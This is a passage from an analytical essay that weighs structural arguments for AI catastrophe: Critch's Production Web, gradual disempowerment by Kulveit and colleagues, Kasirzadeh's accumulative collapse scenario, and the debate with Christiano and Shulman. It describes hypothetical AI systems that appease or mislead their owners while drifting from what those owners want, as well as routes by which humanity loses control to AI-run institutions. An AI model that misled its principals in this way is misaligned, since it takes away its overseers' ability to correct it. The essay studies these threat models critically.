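2. Firms that automate will take business from firms that don't, and will prefer to trade with other automated firms, whichever firms and jobs go first. *Does not depend on goals.*
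3. Automated firms in a few industries will come to supply everything that they need from one another, without human workers or customers. *Does not depend on goals.*
4. Boards, governments and the public will not agree to stop this in time, because the benefits are large and anyone who holds back alone falls behind. *Goals matter only if the systems deliberately appease or mislead people.*
5. Once the firms no longer need people, they will go on using land, water and air for production and won't keep enough of these for people to live on. *Goals matter a great deal.*
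6. People will be unable to stop the firms by force. *Goals matter if AI systems defend the firms against their own owners.*
7. Humanity will therefore die out. *Follows from the premises above.*

Premises 1 to 4 rely on competition and on people's failure to cooperate, but even they are open to dispute. One early reader who admired the post thought Critch was wrong to assume that a large part of the economy will always make the most efficient change, because big firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may object.

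Premise 5 is the most important. Critch and Russell's fourth step shows that automated firms would have no commercial reason to protect people, but they could have another reason. Suppose a mining company has a million shareholders and an AI chief executive that really does try to serve them. The company doesn't need to sell the shareholders anything, but the AI still has a reason to make sure they can breathe. The argument therefore has to explain why firms would stop serving their owners.

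In 2021 Critch appeared to explain this by the firms' objectives. He wrote that one could loosely describe each firm as maximising production, but that the firms' "true objectives" were "large and opaque networks of parameters" that training had tuned during the early software boom. He added that people in the story eventually realise these objectives are misaligned with human survival. If the systems running the firms have these objectives, premise 5 rests on many misaligned agents, and the story becomes a multipolar version of the agent-centred argument. Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, among others, objected on roughly these grounds.

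Critch instead treats alignment as a matter of degree. In his account, boards tell automated chief executives to consult them less and less to keep up with rivals, though each board wishes the others would stop. The systems follow instructions, but with every step the firms drift a little further from what people want. To show the danger of treating "nearly aligned" as "aligned", he pointed out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself as many times is practically zero. The comparison is apt if small errors accumulate and nobody corrects them, but much less worrying if owners can notice a bad decision and reverse it.

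Critch and Russell also tell a smaller story in which the harm doesn't depend on the AI's goals. Employers use a freely available algorithm to predict whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find jobs, and some of them steal to meet basic needs. Police use the same algorithm to choose whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people, and the algorithm then predicts more arrests. This loop ruins lives even though the algorithm does what its users ask, but it harms only part of the population. Critch and Russell claim that all of humanity could lose power in a similar way, and they use the Production Web to show how. The firms' learned objectives enter the argument at this point, where the harm has to spread from some people to everyone.

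### Two explanations of one catastrophe

Critch describes two ways to explain an extinction like the one in the Production Web. The agent-focused explanation is that many agents destroyed humanity together, each playing a significant part but none primarily responsible. The agent-agnostic explanation is that competitive pressure to produce led to processes that gradually excluded people from controlling the world and then from existing.

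Critch thinks the two explanations are as compatible as chemistry and biology, which both describe the human body. The agent-focused explanation suggests giving every agent a strong preference against marginalising or killing people. The agent-agnostic one suggests reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and finding more cooperative ways for firms to deal with one another. He considers both kinds of remedy valuable and arguably necessary.

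Even if Critch is right that his two explanations are compatible, his chemistry analogy doesn't show that the Production Web and a takeover by one misaligned system are the same argument. Chemistry and biology are compatible because both descriptions involve the same molecules. Likewise, both of Critch's explanations describe the Production Web, and the agent-focused one is about its many agents, not a single system that seizes power.

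Critch also offers an optional definition for readers who prefer to treat a RAAP as an agent. An agent R is a RAAP running on agents A₁ to Aₙ if it meets two conditions. First, its boundary with its surroundings cuts across the boundaries of the agents it runs on, as a market includes some but not all of each trader's activity. Second, it tends to keep functioning when someone interferes with the part of it that runs on any one of those agents. Critch thinks the definition might lead to interesting research but recommends against using it to read his post.

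His advice is sensible, because the definition of "agent" could settle the dispute by wording alone. If a competitive economy counted as an agent, one could say that it had goals nobody intended, and the Production Web would seem to contain a misaligned agent, even though a market is not an AI system.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, whom Critch credits with input on the concept, wrote as tkgilbert that a setting is agent-agnostic when roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the decisive choices better than the particular agents do. To understand a multipolar failure, one would ask whether the market has monopolies, how regulation works, whether firms are likely to capture their regulators, and whether there are unions. He thought the most likely route to such a failure was a market failure that might call for new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms.

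Gilbert's version is more modest than Critch's stories, because roles can explain an outcome better than individuals do without making the outcome hard to prevent. If the rules of a market matter most, changing them might prevent the catastrophe. His version is also easier to check, because one can compare industries with different structures. Another early reader asked for a study of a single RAAP, covering its causes and the evidence that it exists. Critch's post didn't contain one, and relied on readers being familiar enough with competitive markets to find the stories believable.

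### Critch's estimates

In 2021 Critch thought there was at least a 10% chance of a race to the bottom this century, in which two or more cultures would each keep reducing their control over their technology, and its safety for people, until humanity died out against its will. He thought a world takeover by a single power had at most about a 3% chance. He gave these figures as prediction-market prices at which he would buy a bet on the first outcome and sell a bet on the second. He said both figures had come down considerably over the previous three years.

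By October 2024 he was much more pessimistic. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024), he put the chance of human extinction from AI at 85%. He gave a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do any intellectual work people can, and die as a result. He gave "an additional 50%" chance that people would survive that period but gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI, until pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict killed them. He placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying by 2050.

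Critch added the two figures because they cover separate outcomes. In replies to readers of the healthtech post, he explained that if a loss of control led to extinction through automated industry, he would count it in the 35%. The 50% covers only worlds without such an event. His estimates therefore imply a probability of 50/65, or about 77%, that humanity would later go extinct if it got through the arrival of AGI.

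The 2021 and 2024 estimates cover different events. A loss of control over an early system need not lead to a single power ruling the world, and in 2021 Critch was thinking about the whole century. Still, he considered the gradual route more likely in both years. Neither set of numbers comes from a model that others could check. Critch bases his expectation that AGI will arrive soon on years of research and private forecasting, and says he doesn't expect debate to change it.

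The 2024 post also changes the explanation for premise 5. Critch divides the economy into industries that machines need, such as mining, construction and freight, and industries that serve people, such as farming, health care and education. He expects the machine industries to grow at the expense of the human ones, because between 1% and 10% of people will tolerate this and gain power as it happens. He calls their attitude successionism, the acceptance that machines will replace humanity. Some successionists would welcome being replaced, while others would care more about their own goals or think only about the next few years.

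Critch says that the AI systems in this process may be aligned with their successionist users, so making AI systems obedient would not prevent it. This gives the mining company a reason to neglect its shareholders even if no AI has the wrong goals. But this explanation depends on what some people want, and the evidence for that is thin. Critch estimates from conversations with hundreds of colleagues that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, accept human extinction in the service of other goals. What people say in conversation may not predict what they would do with a company.

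If committed successionists were the main cause of the catastrophe, it would look more like deliberate misuse than like a process that continues regardless of who takes part. The 2024 argument would stay close to the competitive pressure that Critch started with if ordinary selfishness and short-sightedness were enough to cause the catastrophe.

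## Gradual disempowerment and the accumulative hypothesis, written out as arguments

Critch first explained why the automated firms in his Production Web scenario stop looking after people by pointing to the firms' opaque objectives, and later to the wishes of a minority of humans. Kulveit and colleagues' explanation requires neither. They think that firms, states and cultures have served people fairly well because these institutions could not run without human labour and thought. Once machines do that work, the reason disappears, even if nobody intended it to.

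Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud published this argument for gradual disempowerment in full in January 2025. A shorter version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), appeared later that year in the peer-reviewed proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning.

### The six claims

Unlike Critch, Kulveit and colleagues state their argument as a list. In shortened form:

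1. People depend on large societal systems, such as the economy and the state, which for the most part encourage and produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, through actions such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems run on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems need less human labour and thought, both kinds of influence will weaken, and the outcomes may drift away from what people want.
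4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can worsen drift in the others.
6. If the systems drift far enough together, people will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

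None of these claims refers to an AI system with goals that nobody intended. Claim 4 comes closest, but there the problem begins with the institution. A social media company that earns more when users can't stop scrolling already has a reason to keep them scrolling, and an AI system may be better at it.

Kulveit and colleagues use the word "alignment" for societal systems as well as for AI, which can confuse readers who know only the AI sense. They call an economy aligned if it broadly rewards and produces what people want. This is looser than intent alignment, because an economy has no principal and isn't trying to do anything. Suppose every newspaper in a country tells its AI editor to win subscribers within the law, and every editor does exactly that. Each editor is intent-aligned, but the newspapers may still leave their readers angry and badly informed.

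"Gradual Disempowerment" makes modest assumptions about individual AI systems. They must be good and cheap enough to replace people in most roles, but they don't have to conspire, deceive anyone or seek power, and each may successfully follow the local goal that its firm or ministry gave it. According to the paper, aligning each system would not be enough to prevent the process, but that leaves open whether it is necessary.

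The argument also assumes that an institution's AI systems serve the institution rather than the people nominally in charge of it. If a ministry's systems obeyed the minister personally, the likely result would be a minister with far too much power, which is a different danger. One early reader of Kulveit and colleagues thought the forces they describe were more likely to lead to that concentration of power, or to plainly misaligned AI, than to the disempowerment of everyone. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a longer critical reply, makes the same objection to the argument's most convincing versions. The central dispute is therefore how much of the argument holds if AI systems do what their principals want.

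### Why institutions serve people

Explicit alignment is deliberate steering, as when voters remove a government or shoppers stop buying a product. Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's labour and cooperation, which can happen without anyone intending it. For example, a mining company in a remote town might pay for a clinic because it needs healthy workers. If robots replace the workers, the townspeople can still petition the company to keep the clinic open, but the company no longer loses anything by refusing.

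The clinic example also shows why Kulveit and colleagues expect both kinds of alignment to weaken together. Petitions, votes and boycotts are more effective when the people behind them can also stop working. They add that implicit alignment is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

That also makes the claim hard to check, and history suggests that being needed does not protect people unless they can withhold their labour. Caribbean sugar planters depended completely on enslaved workers, yet were able to treat them with extreme cruelty because the workers could not leave and could refuse to work only at terrible risk.

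Institutions also support some people whose work they don't need. Rich countries support pensioners who will never hold a job again, partly because pensioners vote and partly because their children care about them. A whole population might live this way after automation, but today's pensioners are weak evidence about a society in which nobody works, because they live among workers who pay for the pensions and can insist on receiving their own one day.

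### The economy

Kulveit and colleagues use US figures in which about 60% of GDP goes to workers and about 70% is consumer spending. People therefore influence the economy both as workers, whom firms have to attract, and as customers, whom firms have to please. Most customers get their money from work, so losing wages weakens both kinds of influence.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others that the machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because it could compete for the new jobs as well. Firms would also face the competitive pressure that drives Critch's Production Web. A firm can copy a program in minutes, whereas training another thousand engineers takes years. Laws change slowly, and students may stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which would leave only machines able to do them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), on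 how people give up judgement to AI assistants, adds an intermediate stage in which people have to compete with teams of humans and AI.

A simplified model shows what this could do to wages. Let output be

Y = A × K^0.4 × (L + M)^0.6

where A is the level of technology, K is capital such as land and buildings, L is the number of human workers and M is the number of machines that each do one person's work. If everyone earns what they add to output, workers receive 60% of it when there are no machines. Now add nine machines for every worker. People are one-tenth of the workforce, so their share of output falls to 6%.

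The effect on wages depends on whether capital grows too. If capital also grows tenfold, output grows tenfold and each worker earns the same as before. If capital can't grow, perhaps because the scarce input is land, wages fall by 60% even though output about quadruples.

These two cases roughly match Kulveit and colleagues' distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people lose influence compared with the systems around them, although they may be comfortable or even richer. In absolute disempowerment, people become worse off outright and may eventually struggle to get food, housing and other necessities. The first can turn into the second if the machine economy starts to compete for the land and energy people need.

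The obvious objection to the model is that it leaves out ownership. If the workers also owned the machines, they would receive the machines' 54% of output on top of their own 6%, and losing wages would not make them poor. But property depends on a state to enforce it. A worker who loses her savings can go on earning, while someone who lives entirely on shares has nothing to fall back on if a government taxes them away or a court stops protecting them. Owning a small part of every firm also gives a person very little say over what any of them does. Worker ownership is therefore a good reply to the prediction of poverty, at least while the state is reliable, but a weaker reply to the prediction of lost influence.

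### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as something that evolves. Ideas, stories and customs spread from person to person, and the ones that spread best aren't necessarily good for the people who adopt them. But until now, every idea has needed people to hold it. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade its members to have children, grew to several thousand people in nineteenth-century America and then dwindled to a handful, and their beliefs declined with them.

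AI could remove this limit. If AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, an idea can spread without keeping its human carriers healthy or productive. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is sceptical about much of the rest of the argument but agrees on this point. It says cultural evolution has been limited to ideas that leave people economically productive, and therefore alive, and that this limit would disappear once human labour was obsolete.

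Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people can still choose what to read and whom to talk to, culture largely forms the preferences behind those choices. Someone who spends most evenings with an AI companion may come to prefer that company, and may then vote and shop accordingly. The idea that people ought to hand over decisions to AI as quickly as possible might spread this way, and the firms that sell the systems would have a strong incentive to promote it.

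How far this goes depends on how much influence extra volume brings. Suppose that groups who favour human control pay for 1% of AI-written material and everyone else pays for 99%. If a small budget is enough to make material as absorbing as readers can tolerate, the 1% might compete on nearly equal terms, and readers might prefer it because it takes their side. The argument holds only if larger budgets keep buying more influence, and there is little evidence on whether they would.

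### The state

Governments have needed their citizens for taxes, administration and force. The need for force matters most in a crisis. In 1917, soldiers in Petrograd who had orders to fire on demonstrators mutinied and joined them, and the tsar abdicated within days. A government whose police and army consist of machines would not run that risk. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to take over much of the drafting, interpretation and enforcement of law. A citizen contesting a decision about her benefits might need one AI system to explain the statute and another to argue her case to the system that had applied it.

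*Gradual Disempowerment* compares a future state that gets most of its tax from AI companies to a rentier state, whose government lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. A rentier government has less need to bargain with its citizens, because it can pay for services without relying on their taxes and can often buy off opponents. A government funded mostly by AI companies would likewise have little financial reason to care whether its citizens were represented, educated or productive.

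The comparison with oil states probably understates the danger in one way, because those states still need loyal soldiers and officials. It may overstate the danger in another, since Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and remains one, which suggests that good institutions can survive a change in how the government is funded. But most Norwegians still work and pay tax, so Norway doesn't show what happens when a government can do without them.

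Relative disempowerment in politics might look pleasant, since an efficient state could provide excellent services while elections had less and less effect. Under absolute disempowerment, citizens become a cost or a security problem for the state to manage. Kulveit and colleagues compare people at this extreme to cattle on an industrial farm.

### Why one system may not rescue another

When markets failed to limit working hours, voters used the state to do it. People might hope to repair the damage from AI in the same way, with each system correcting the others. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons for doubt:

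- A drifting system pushes on the rest. Companies that profit from automation can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, and the resulting laws and attitudes make further automation easier.
- The same pressure acts on all the systems at once. An AI system that is cheaper than a clerk in a bank is also cheaper than a clerk in a ministry, so people may find no unaffected system with which to do the repairing.
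- A rescue can shift the burden onto whichever system carries it out, and people then depend on that system staying aligned.

Redistribution by the state is the clearest example. Suppose wages collapse, voters demand that the government tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, and the government does so. Nobody is poor, and most people are better off than when they had jobs.

These dependencies have changed, though. Companies used to need workers, the government needed taxpayers, and people needed both companies and the government. Now people need the government's payment, the government needs the companies' taxes, and neither the companies nor the government needs people for anything except votes. The companies want to pay less tax, and they have better lobbyists than the recipients and can threaten to move abroad. Citizens cannot gain leverage by striking, because nobody depends on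 their work.

The payment can fail even if no government abolishes it. If its value falls 3% a year relative to the price of housing, food and energy, it buys less than half as much after twenty-five years. The loss in any one year is small enough to blame on a tight budget.

This example shows only that redistribution could fail, not that it would. Votes may be enough to protect the payment, as they have protected state pensions in many countries, and a constitution could tie the payment to prices. The claim that voting loses its force once people have no other leverage needs the most support. Kulveit and colleagues offer several mechanisms for this, such as persuasive AI and a state that can rule without cooperation, but each is also a forecast.

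### From lost influence to extinction

The largest gap in the argument is in claim 6. Kulveit and colleagues reason that because human flourishing requires substantial resources worldwide, a permanent global loss of influence could plausibly lead to extinction or something similar. This inference is fairly easy to make if the disempowerment is absolute. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, diagrams this step as AI displacing people from paid work until they cannot afford to survive.

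Relative disempowerment is much further from extinction. As a rough calculation, if keeping one person alive costs $1,000 a year, keeping eight billion alive costs $8 trillion, a little under 8% of today's world output. If the economy grew a hundredfold, the same support would cost less than 0.1% of output. Whoever controlled that economy would need to care only a little about people to keep them all alive.

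The calculation is only partly reassuring. A hundredfold larger economy might bid up the price of land and energy until $1,000 was no longer enough to keep a person alive. People have also wiped out species that would have been cheap to protect, mostly because nobody with power over the land made protecting them a priority. Still, extinction requires nearly total indifference for a very long time, and none of the first five claims establishes that.

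Others fill the gap with a judgement about the odds. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) treats gradual disempowerment as the default outcome if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, even if each AI system is aligned to its user. He thinks humans are unlikely to survive it for long. He allows that people might deliberately plan a future they do not control and have it turn out well, but thinks this would be very hard and that losing control by accident makes the chances much worse. The worry is reasonable, but he asserts it more than he derives it.

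The argument does not depend on extinction, however, because a permanent loss of control over humanity's future is an existential catastrophe even if everyone is well fed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats this as a separate endpoint, in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have lost meaningful influence and any realistic way to regain it. It scores the two conditions separately. One score measures how much influence people have, from 0 to 1, and the other is low when the loss is likely to be permanent. A society could score low on influence and still recover.

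The argument then depends mostly on the loss being permanent, which is hard to judge from inside the process. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects British taxes in the king's name, although the king has no say in how they are spent. Humanity could likewise keep its formal authority without real power. But the English crown lost its power in stages, with reversals. Parliament's army defeated Charles I and had him executed in 1649, the monarchy returned in 1660, and James II lost his throne in 1688. Lost influence can be regained, so anyone forecasting a permanent loss has to explain why that wouldn't happen this time. Kulveit and colleagues point to machines that can do everything people can, which no king's subjects had. This is a good reason to expect recovery to be harder, but it doesn't show that recovery would be impossible.

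### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's slow catastrophe works differently. In the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the economy and the state may run better than ever while they stop serving people. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis they break down, because smaller harms have worn away society's resilience, its ability to absorb shocks and recover. Her argument has roughly these premises:

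1. Many different AI systems will cause harms that are serious locally but far from existential.
2. Because the economy, politics and the military are closely connected, these harms will spread from one to another and make each other worse.
3. As the harms build up, society will become less able to correct itself.
4. A shock that a healthier society would have survived will then set off failures in many places at once.
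5. Society will not recover from them.

She compares this to climate change, in which individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total. She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER", where MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

By 2040 in her scenario, AI assistants run much of daily life and even refrigerators exchange data. Propaganda tailored to each person and convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop more dangerous pathogens. Democracies and dictatorships both monitor their citizens, who start to censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and universal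 basic income has not made up for the loss because of political constraints and companies' resistance to tax. The richest 0.1% hold more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into rival American and Chinese blocs.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Already unstable markets crash. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more mistakes as conditions change. Governments are too busy with problems at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

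The attack triggers the collapse, but Kasirzadeh explains the collapse mostly by the fragility that came before the attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a healthy society would collapse only under a once-in-a-thousand-years shock. Its chance of collapse over thirty years is about 3%. If accumulated damage means that a once-in-fifty-years shock is enough, the chance rises to about 45%, although shocks of any given size are no more frequent. Preventing one cyberattack would not help much, because another shock would probably come along.

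Premise 5 is the weak one, as the claim of permanence was in Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future for good. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a crisis that began in one region and quickly disrupted economies everywhere. The example supports premises 2 and 4 by showing how fast a shock can spread. It gives less support to premise 5, because most economies recovered within a few years. A worldwide collapse, unlike the fall of Rome, would leave no healthy region to send help, but the survivors might still rebuild. Kasirzadeh concludes fairly cautiously that recovery would be extremely difficult and irreversible collapse a real possibility.

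Her MISTER scenario also mixes misuse with a structural cause. Criminals, terrorists and repressive governments do much of the damage, and the structural element is the way the harms combine. Better policing of each harm would slow this process, but not the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which most of the steps are legal and many are popular.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* nonetheless puts the two accounts under one heading, gradual loss of control, with a definition close to Kasirzadeh's and a chain of events from Kulveit and colleagues. The combination is awkward because gradual disempowerment needs AI systems to keep working reliably for a long time, whereas the power cuts in MISTER would shut down many of the data centres they run on. Gradual disempowerment could lead to a collapse, since people who have lost influence over their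 institutions may be slow to repair them. But a collapse could also end gradual disempowerment by forcing the survivors to depend on human labour again.

### Would people fight back?

Both accounts describe a society that slides towards disaster with little effective opposition. Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that societies seldom behave this way. He says that both accounts include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow or reverse it. They treat people as onlookers, although people interpret what is happening to them, organise, and act.

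Jedlička gives several mechanisms that could redirect events. Workers who have lost their jobs or their independence could form a movement against AI, opposed by a bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry. Many of the displaced would be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. He also doubts that disempowerment would spread uniformly across the world, because the European Union has strong traditions of worker protection and market regulation, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over China's economy.

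He also thinks expectations can change the outcome. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A forecast can also defeat itself when people believe it and act to prevent it. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which responses to the expected arrival of powerful AI become strong enough to redirect its development, deployment or governance. This could happen before the AI exists.

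Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair to Kasirzadeh. Her diagram of accumulating harm has a zigzag line representing local recoveries, and in a footnote she asks how one could tell when a system is near the point where negative feedback can no longer contain the escalation. So she allows for corrective feedback but assumes that it eventually fails. But he is right that she does not model how corrective feedback and escalation interact, and organised political resistance has almost no part in her scenario.

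Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and answer that the process also weakens people's ability to resist. A strike is useless if nobody needs the strikers' labour, machine police will not change sides, and AI that shapes opinion can make it harder for people to agree on what to resist. Jedlička notes their assumption that an AI-enhanced security apparatus would prevent a revolution, and thinks they give too little attention to the possibility of conflict.

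Jedlička's historical examples fit their answer better than he suggests. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, failed. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent in thousands of troops. British workers did win the vote and legal trade unions over the following century, but at that time factories could not run without workers. Jedlička also mentions the 2023 strike by the Writers Guild of America, in which screenwriters demanded limits on the use of AI. They won some limits from studios that still needed scripts.

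The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. People have the most leverage early, when AI products are cheap and pleasant and the harm is still small. By the time the harm is obvious, they may have little leverage left. Jedlička's idea of anticipation is the best answer, because people who expect to lose their influence can act while they still have it. But each step in gradual disempowerment is attractive to whoever takes it, and people find it hard to organise against a benefit. Neither side has evidence about which effect would be faster.

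Jedlička accepts that resistance may fail and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. He also accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades or permanently, and that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before sudden unrest interrupts them. Resistance can also do harm, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario, where protests and riots after the blackout make the collapse worse because by then no government can give the protesters what they want.

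## First test: remove the misaligned agent and see whether catastrophe still follows

Suppose every AI system tries to do what its principal wants. Carlsmith's argument then fails, because it needs AI systems with the wrong objectives. If people would still lose control of the future in such a world, the structural accounts have a core argument of their own. Otherwise, they are branches of the agent-centred argument.

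Critics put this supposition to Critch in 2021 and to Kulveit and his co-authors in 2025. Several of them concluded that the catastrophe would either go away or turn into something else. The two sides often had different worlds in mind, because "aligned" can mean several things. Take the AI chief executive of a mining company. Someone might call it aligned because:

- the directors are content with every decision that they see;
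- it tries to do what the directors want, and tells them things they would rather not hear;
- it serves the company's stated purpose, whatever the current directors want; or
- it is one of billions of such systems, and everyone whom the mine affects has a faithful AI too.

A catastrophe that is almost impossible on one of these meanings may be quite likely on another.

### The exchange under Critch's post

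After Critch published his scenarios on 31 March 2021, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, commented that the failures looked like ordinary misalignment, because the management assistants and the DAOs weren't pursuing their owners' goals. Critch asked whether she had found a particular decision that a faithful system wouldn't have made, or was reasoning backwards from the ending. He offered to explain how a highly aligned system could have made any decision she picked out. His challenge is fair, because if a bad ending is enough to prove that some AI was misaligned, no structural account can pass the premise test.

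Christiano looked for such a decision. He pointed out that a firm that served its shareholders perfectly would also automate its staff, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as it could. The harm begins only when the firm uses the proceeds for something other than its owners' benefit, and Christiano couldn't see why it would do that if all its machines wanted to benefit them. He also asked why a faithful chief executive wouldn't explain to its worried board where things were heading. If food and oxygen were running out, he would expect faithful systems to work as hard to secure them as the systems in the story work to build factories.

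Critch answered with his example of company boards that stop meeting regularly with their automated chief executives to keep pace with rivals. A chief executive may warn the directors that its decisions will match their wishes less well, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Critch considered such a system highly aligned because it was following the board's instruction to go faster.

Christiano considered a system misaligned if it keeps him happy with its decisions while moving further and further from what he really wants. He saw this as a central case of the problem that alignment researchers are trying to solve, and would expect exactly this behaviour if they made no progress.

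Christiano's argument is stronger, at least if the system can foresee the harm. The directors want to stay alive, so an AI chief executive that foresees their deaths and carries on because the board hasn't met to stop it isn't trying to do what they want. Critch's argument is stronger if the system can't foresee the harm, which might appear only when thousands of firms make the same choice, or if the system clearly warns the board and the board still doesn't dare to stop while other firms continue. In both cases the AI is trying to do what the directors want, and the catastrophe comes from a failure to predict the harm or to negotiate a joint halt.

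Christiano accepted Critch's point that alignment is a matter of degree, but he did not think the automated chief executive was anywhere near the 0.9999 in Critch's multiplication. Also, if the directors fully repaired the system after every hundred decisions, its score would never fall below 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.99.

The danger therefore depends on how much time and effort the repairs take. Another commenter suggested that this was the real disagreement between Christiano and Critch. A system was only slightly misaligned if a small team can fix it in a couple of days, but seriously misaligned if the repair takes a large part of the effort that went into training it. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected repairs to become much harder as systems grew more capable, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for a competitive firm.

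### Advisers who tell the truth

Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, objected that governments would step in. If alignment works well enough that an AI adviser won't lie to its own user about a coming extermination, the advisers of presidents, generals and company directors will tell them that they are about to die along with everyone else. Shulman noted that the United States produced more than $20 trillion a year, or more than $40 trillion together with its NATO allies and Japan, and that China produced more than $14 trillion. These powers already regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. They are few enough to bargain, and rich enough to give up a lot and still stay ahead of everyone else. Shulman thought that aligning each system reasonably well to its own principal would eliminate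 most of the risk.

He allowed that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He also allowed that his reasoning would fail if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers before those powers could prevent it. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a separate essay, considers a world in which people control several superintelligent systems. It similarly concludes that humanity could survive if the number is small, such as a handful of systems under a few governments. A world with thousands of them could end in catastrophe even if every system obeyed its owner.

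Shulman's reply is most convincing when the threat is death. Governments have done too little about climate change despite decades of clear warnings, partly because the costs of acting come now and the benefits come later to everybody. He expected leaders to treat their own imminent death more like the threat of nuclear war. That is reasonable for the Production Web, in which everyone suffocates or starves. It is much less reassuring about a process that leaves people comfortable but takes away their influence, because an honest adviser would have no emergency to report.

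### Parts that serve and a whole that harms

Critch restated his view in a form that doesn't require a disobedient AI. He said the production web as a whole is misaligned with human culture, but each part is aligned well enough with the people who deal with it that they let it continue.

He imagined, for example, two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Inside A, a group called A′ starts to care only about efficiency and power. It makes A more productive, and it grows so gradually that the leaders of A and B never meet to restrain it. By the time A threatens to dominate B, A's leaders can no longer control A′, and B lets a similar group grow in order to keep up. The AI systems do what their users in A′ want throughout, but those users don't care whether humanity survives.

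Christiano asked why A′ would outgrow people who care about human flourishing but invest just as hard. Critch answered that the easiest way to gain influence would often be to invest in A′ or copy it. He also relied on computer scientist Wei Dai's suggestion that groups with uniform values might coordinate better than groups with mixed values and so outcompete them.

Christiano wanted an example of this coordination. Suppose the United States and China both make widgets. American firms that gave their know-how to Chinese rivals would do worse than American firms that sold it, so competition would drive out the firms that gave it away. Critch replied that two highly automated monopolies might still agree to charge each other less if both gained. But firms whose AI systems were faithful to their owners would make that deal too, so it gives no special advantage to firms that have stopped caring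 about people. Critch then said he would try to collect the confusions in a new post, but he had still not given a concrete example for his best argument that catastrophe could happen without misaligned AI.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for his *Alignment Newsletter*, saw failures of both coordination and intent alignment in the Production Web. He thought the story would no longer be very plausible if people eliminated either failure or made it much less severe, and Critch agreed. So by Critch's own account, the Production Web depends heavily on misaligned AI. It depends as heavily on failed coordination, which Carlsmith uses only to explain why people deploy dangerous systems.

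Critch's Flash War scenario does better on this test. One commenter described a version in which military leaders delegate to AI systems that are mostly faithful but bad at bargaining. The systems recommend hair-trigger threats, sincerely believing them to be the best strategy. The leaders agree, something sets off the threats, and the war moves too fast for anyone to stop it. Shulman doubted that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems, and thought a system powerful enough to run a nuclear force ought to be able to forecast the danger. The commenter replied that leaders might see a system do well at many other tasks and wrongly assume it was good at bargaining too.

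Shulman's objection lowers the probability without touching the logic, since a faithful system can still make the mistake that starts the war.

### How fast caution loses ground

Critch's underlying claim was that groups that use their resources only to get more will outgrow groups that spend some on people. Christiano agreed that such groups would grow faster but thought the process was far too slow to matter. In his example, the average savings rate in an economy is 99% and his own is 95%. By the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, he said, his share would have fallen by about half.

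The size of the effect follows from a simple model. Suppose everyone earns the same return r on their wealth. A group that reinvests a fraction s of its income grows at the rate r × s, and an economy with an average fraction S grows at the rate r × S. When the economy has grown by a factor G, the group has grown by a factor G^(s/S), so its share of the total has changed by the factor

G^(s/S − 1)

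With s = 0.95, S = 0.99 and G = 10,000, the exponent is about −0.0404, so the group keeps about 69% of its original share. This is more than Christiano's rough figure suggests, which strengthens his case. The group's share wouldn't fall by half until the economy had grown about 28 million-fold.

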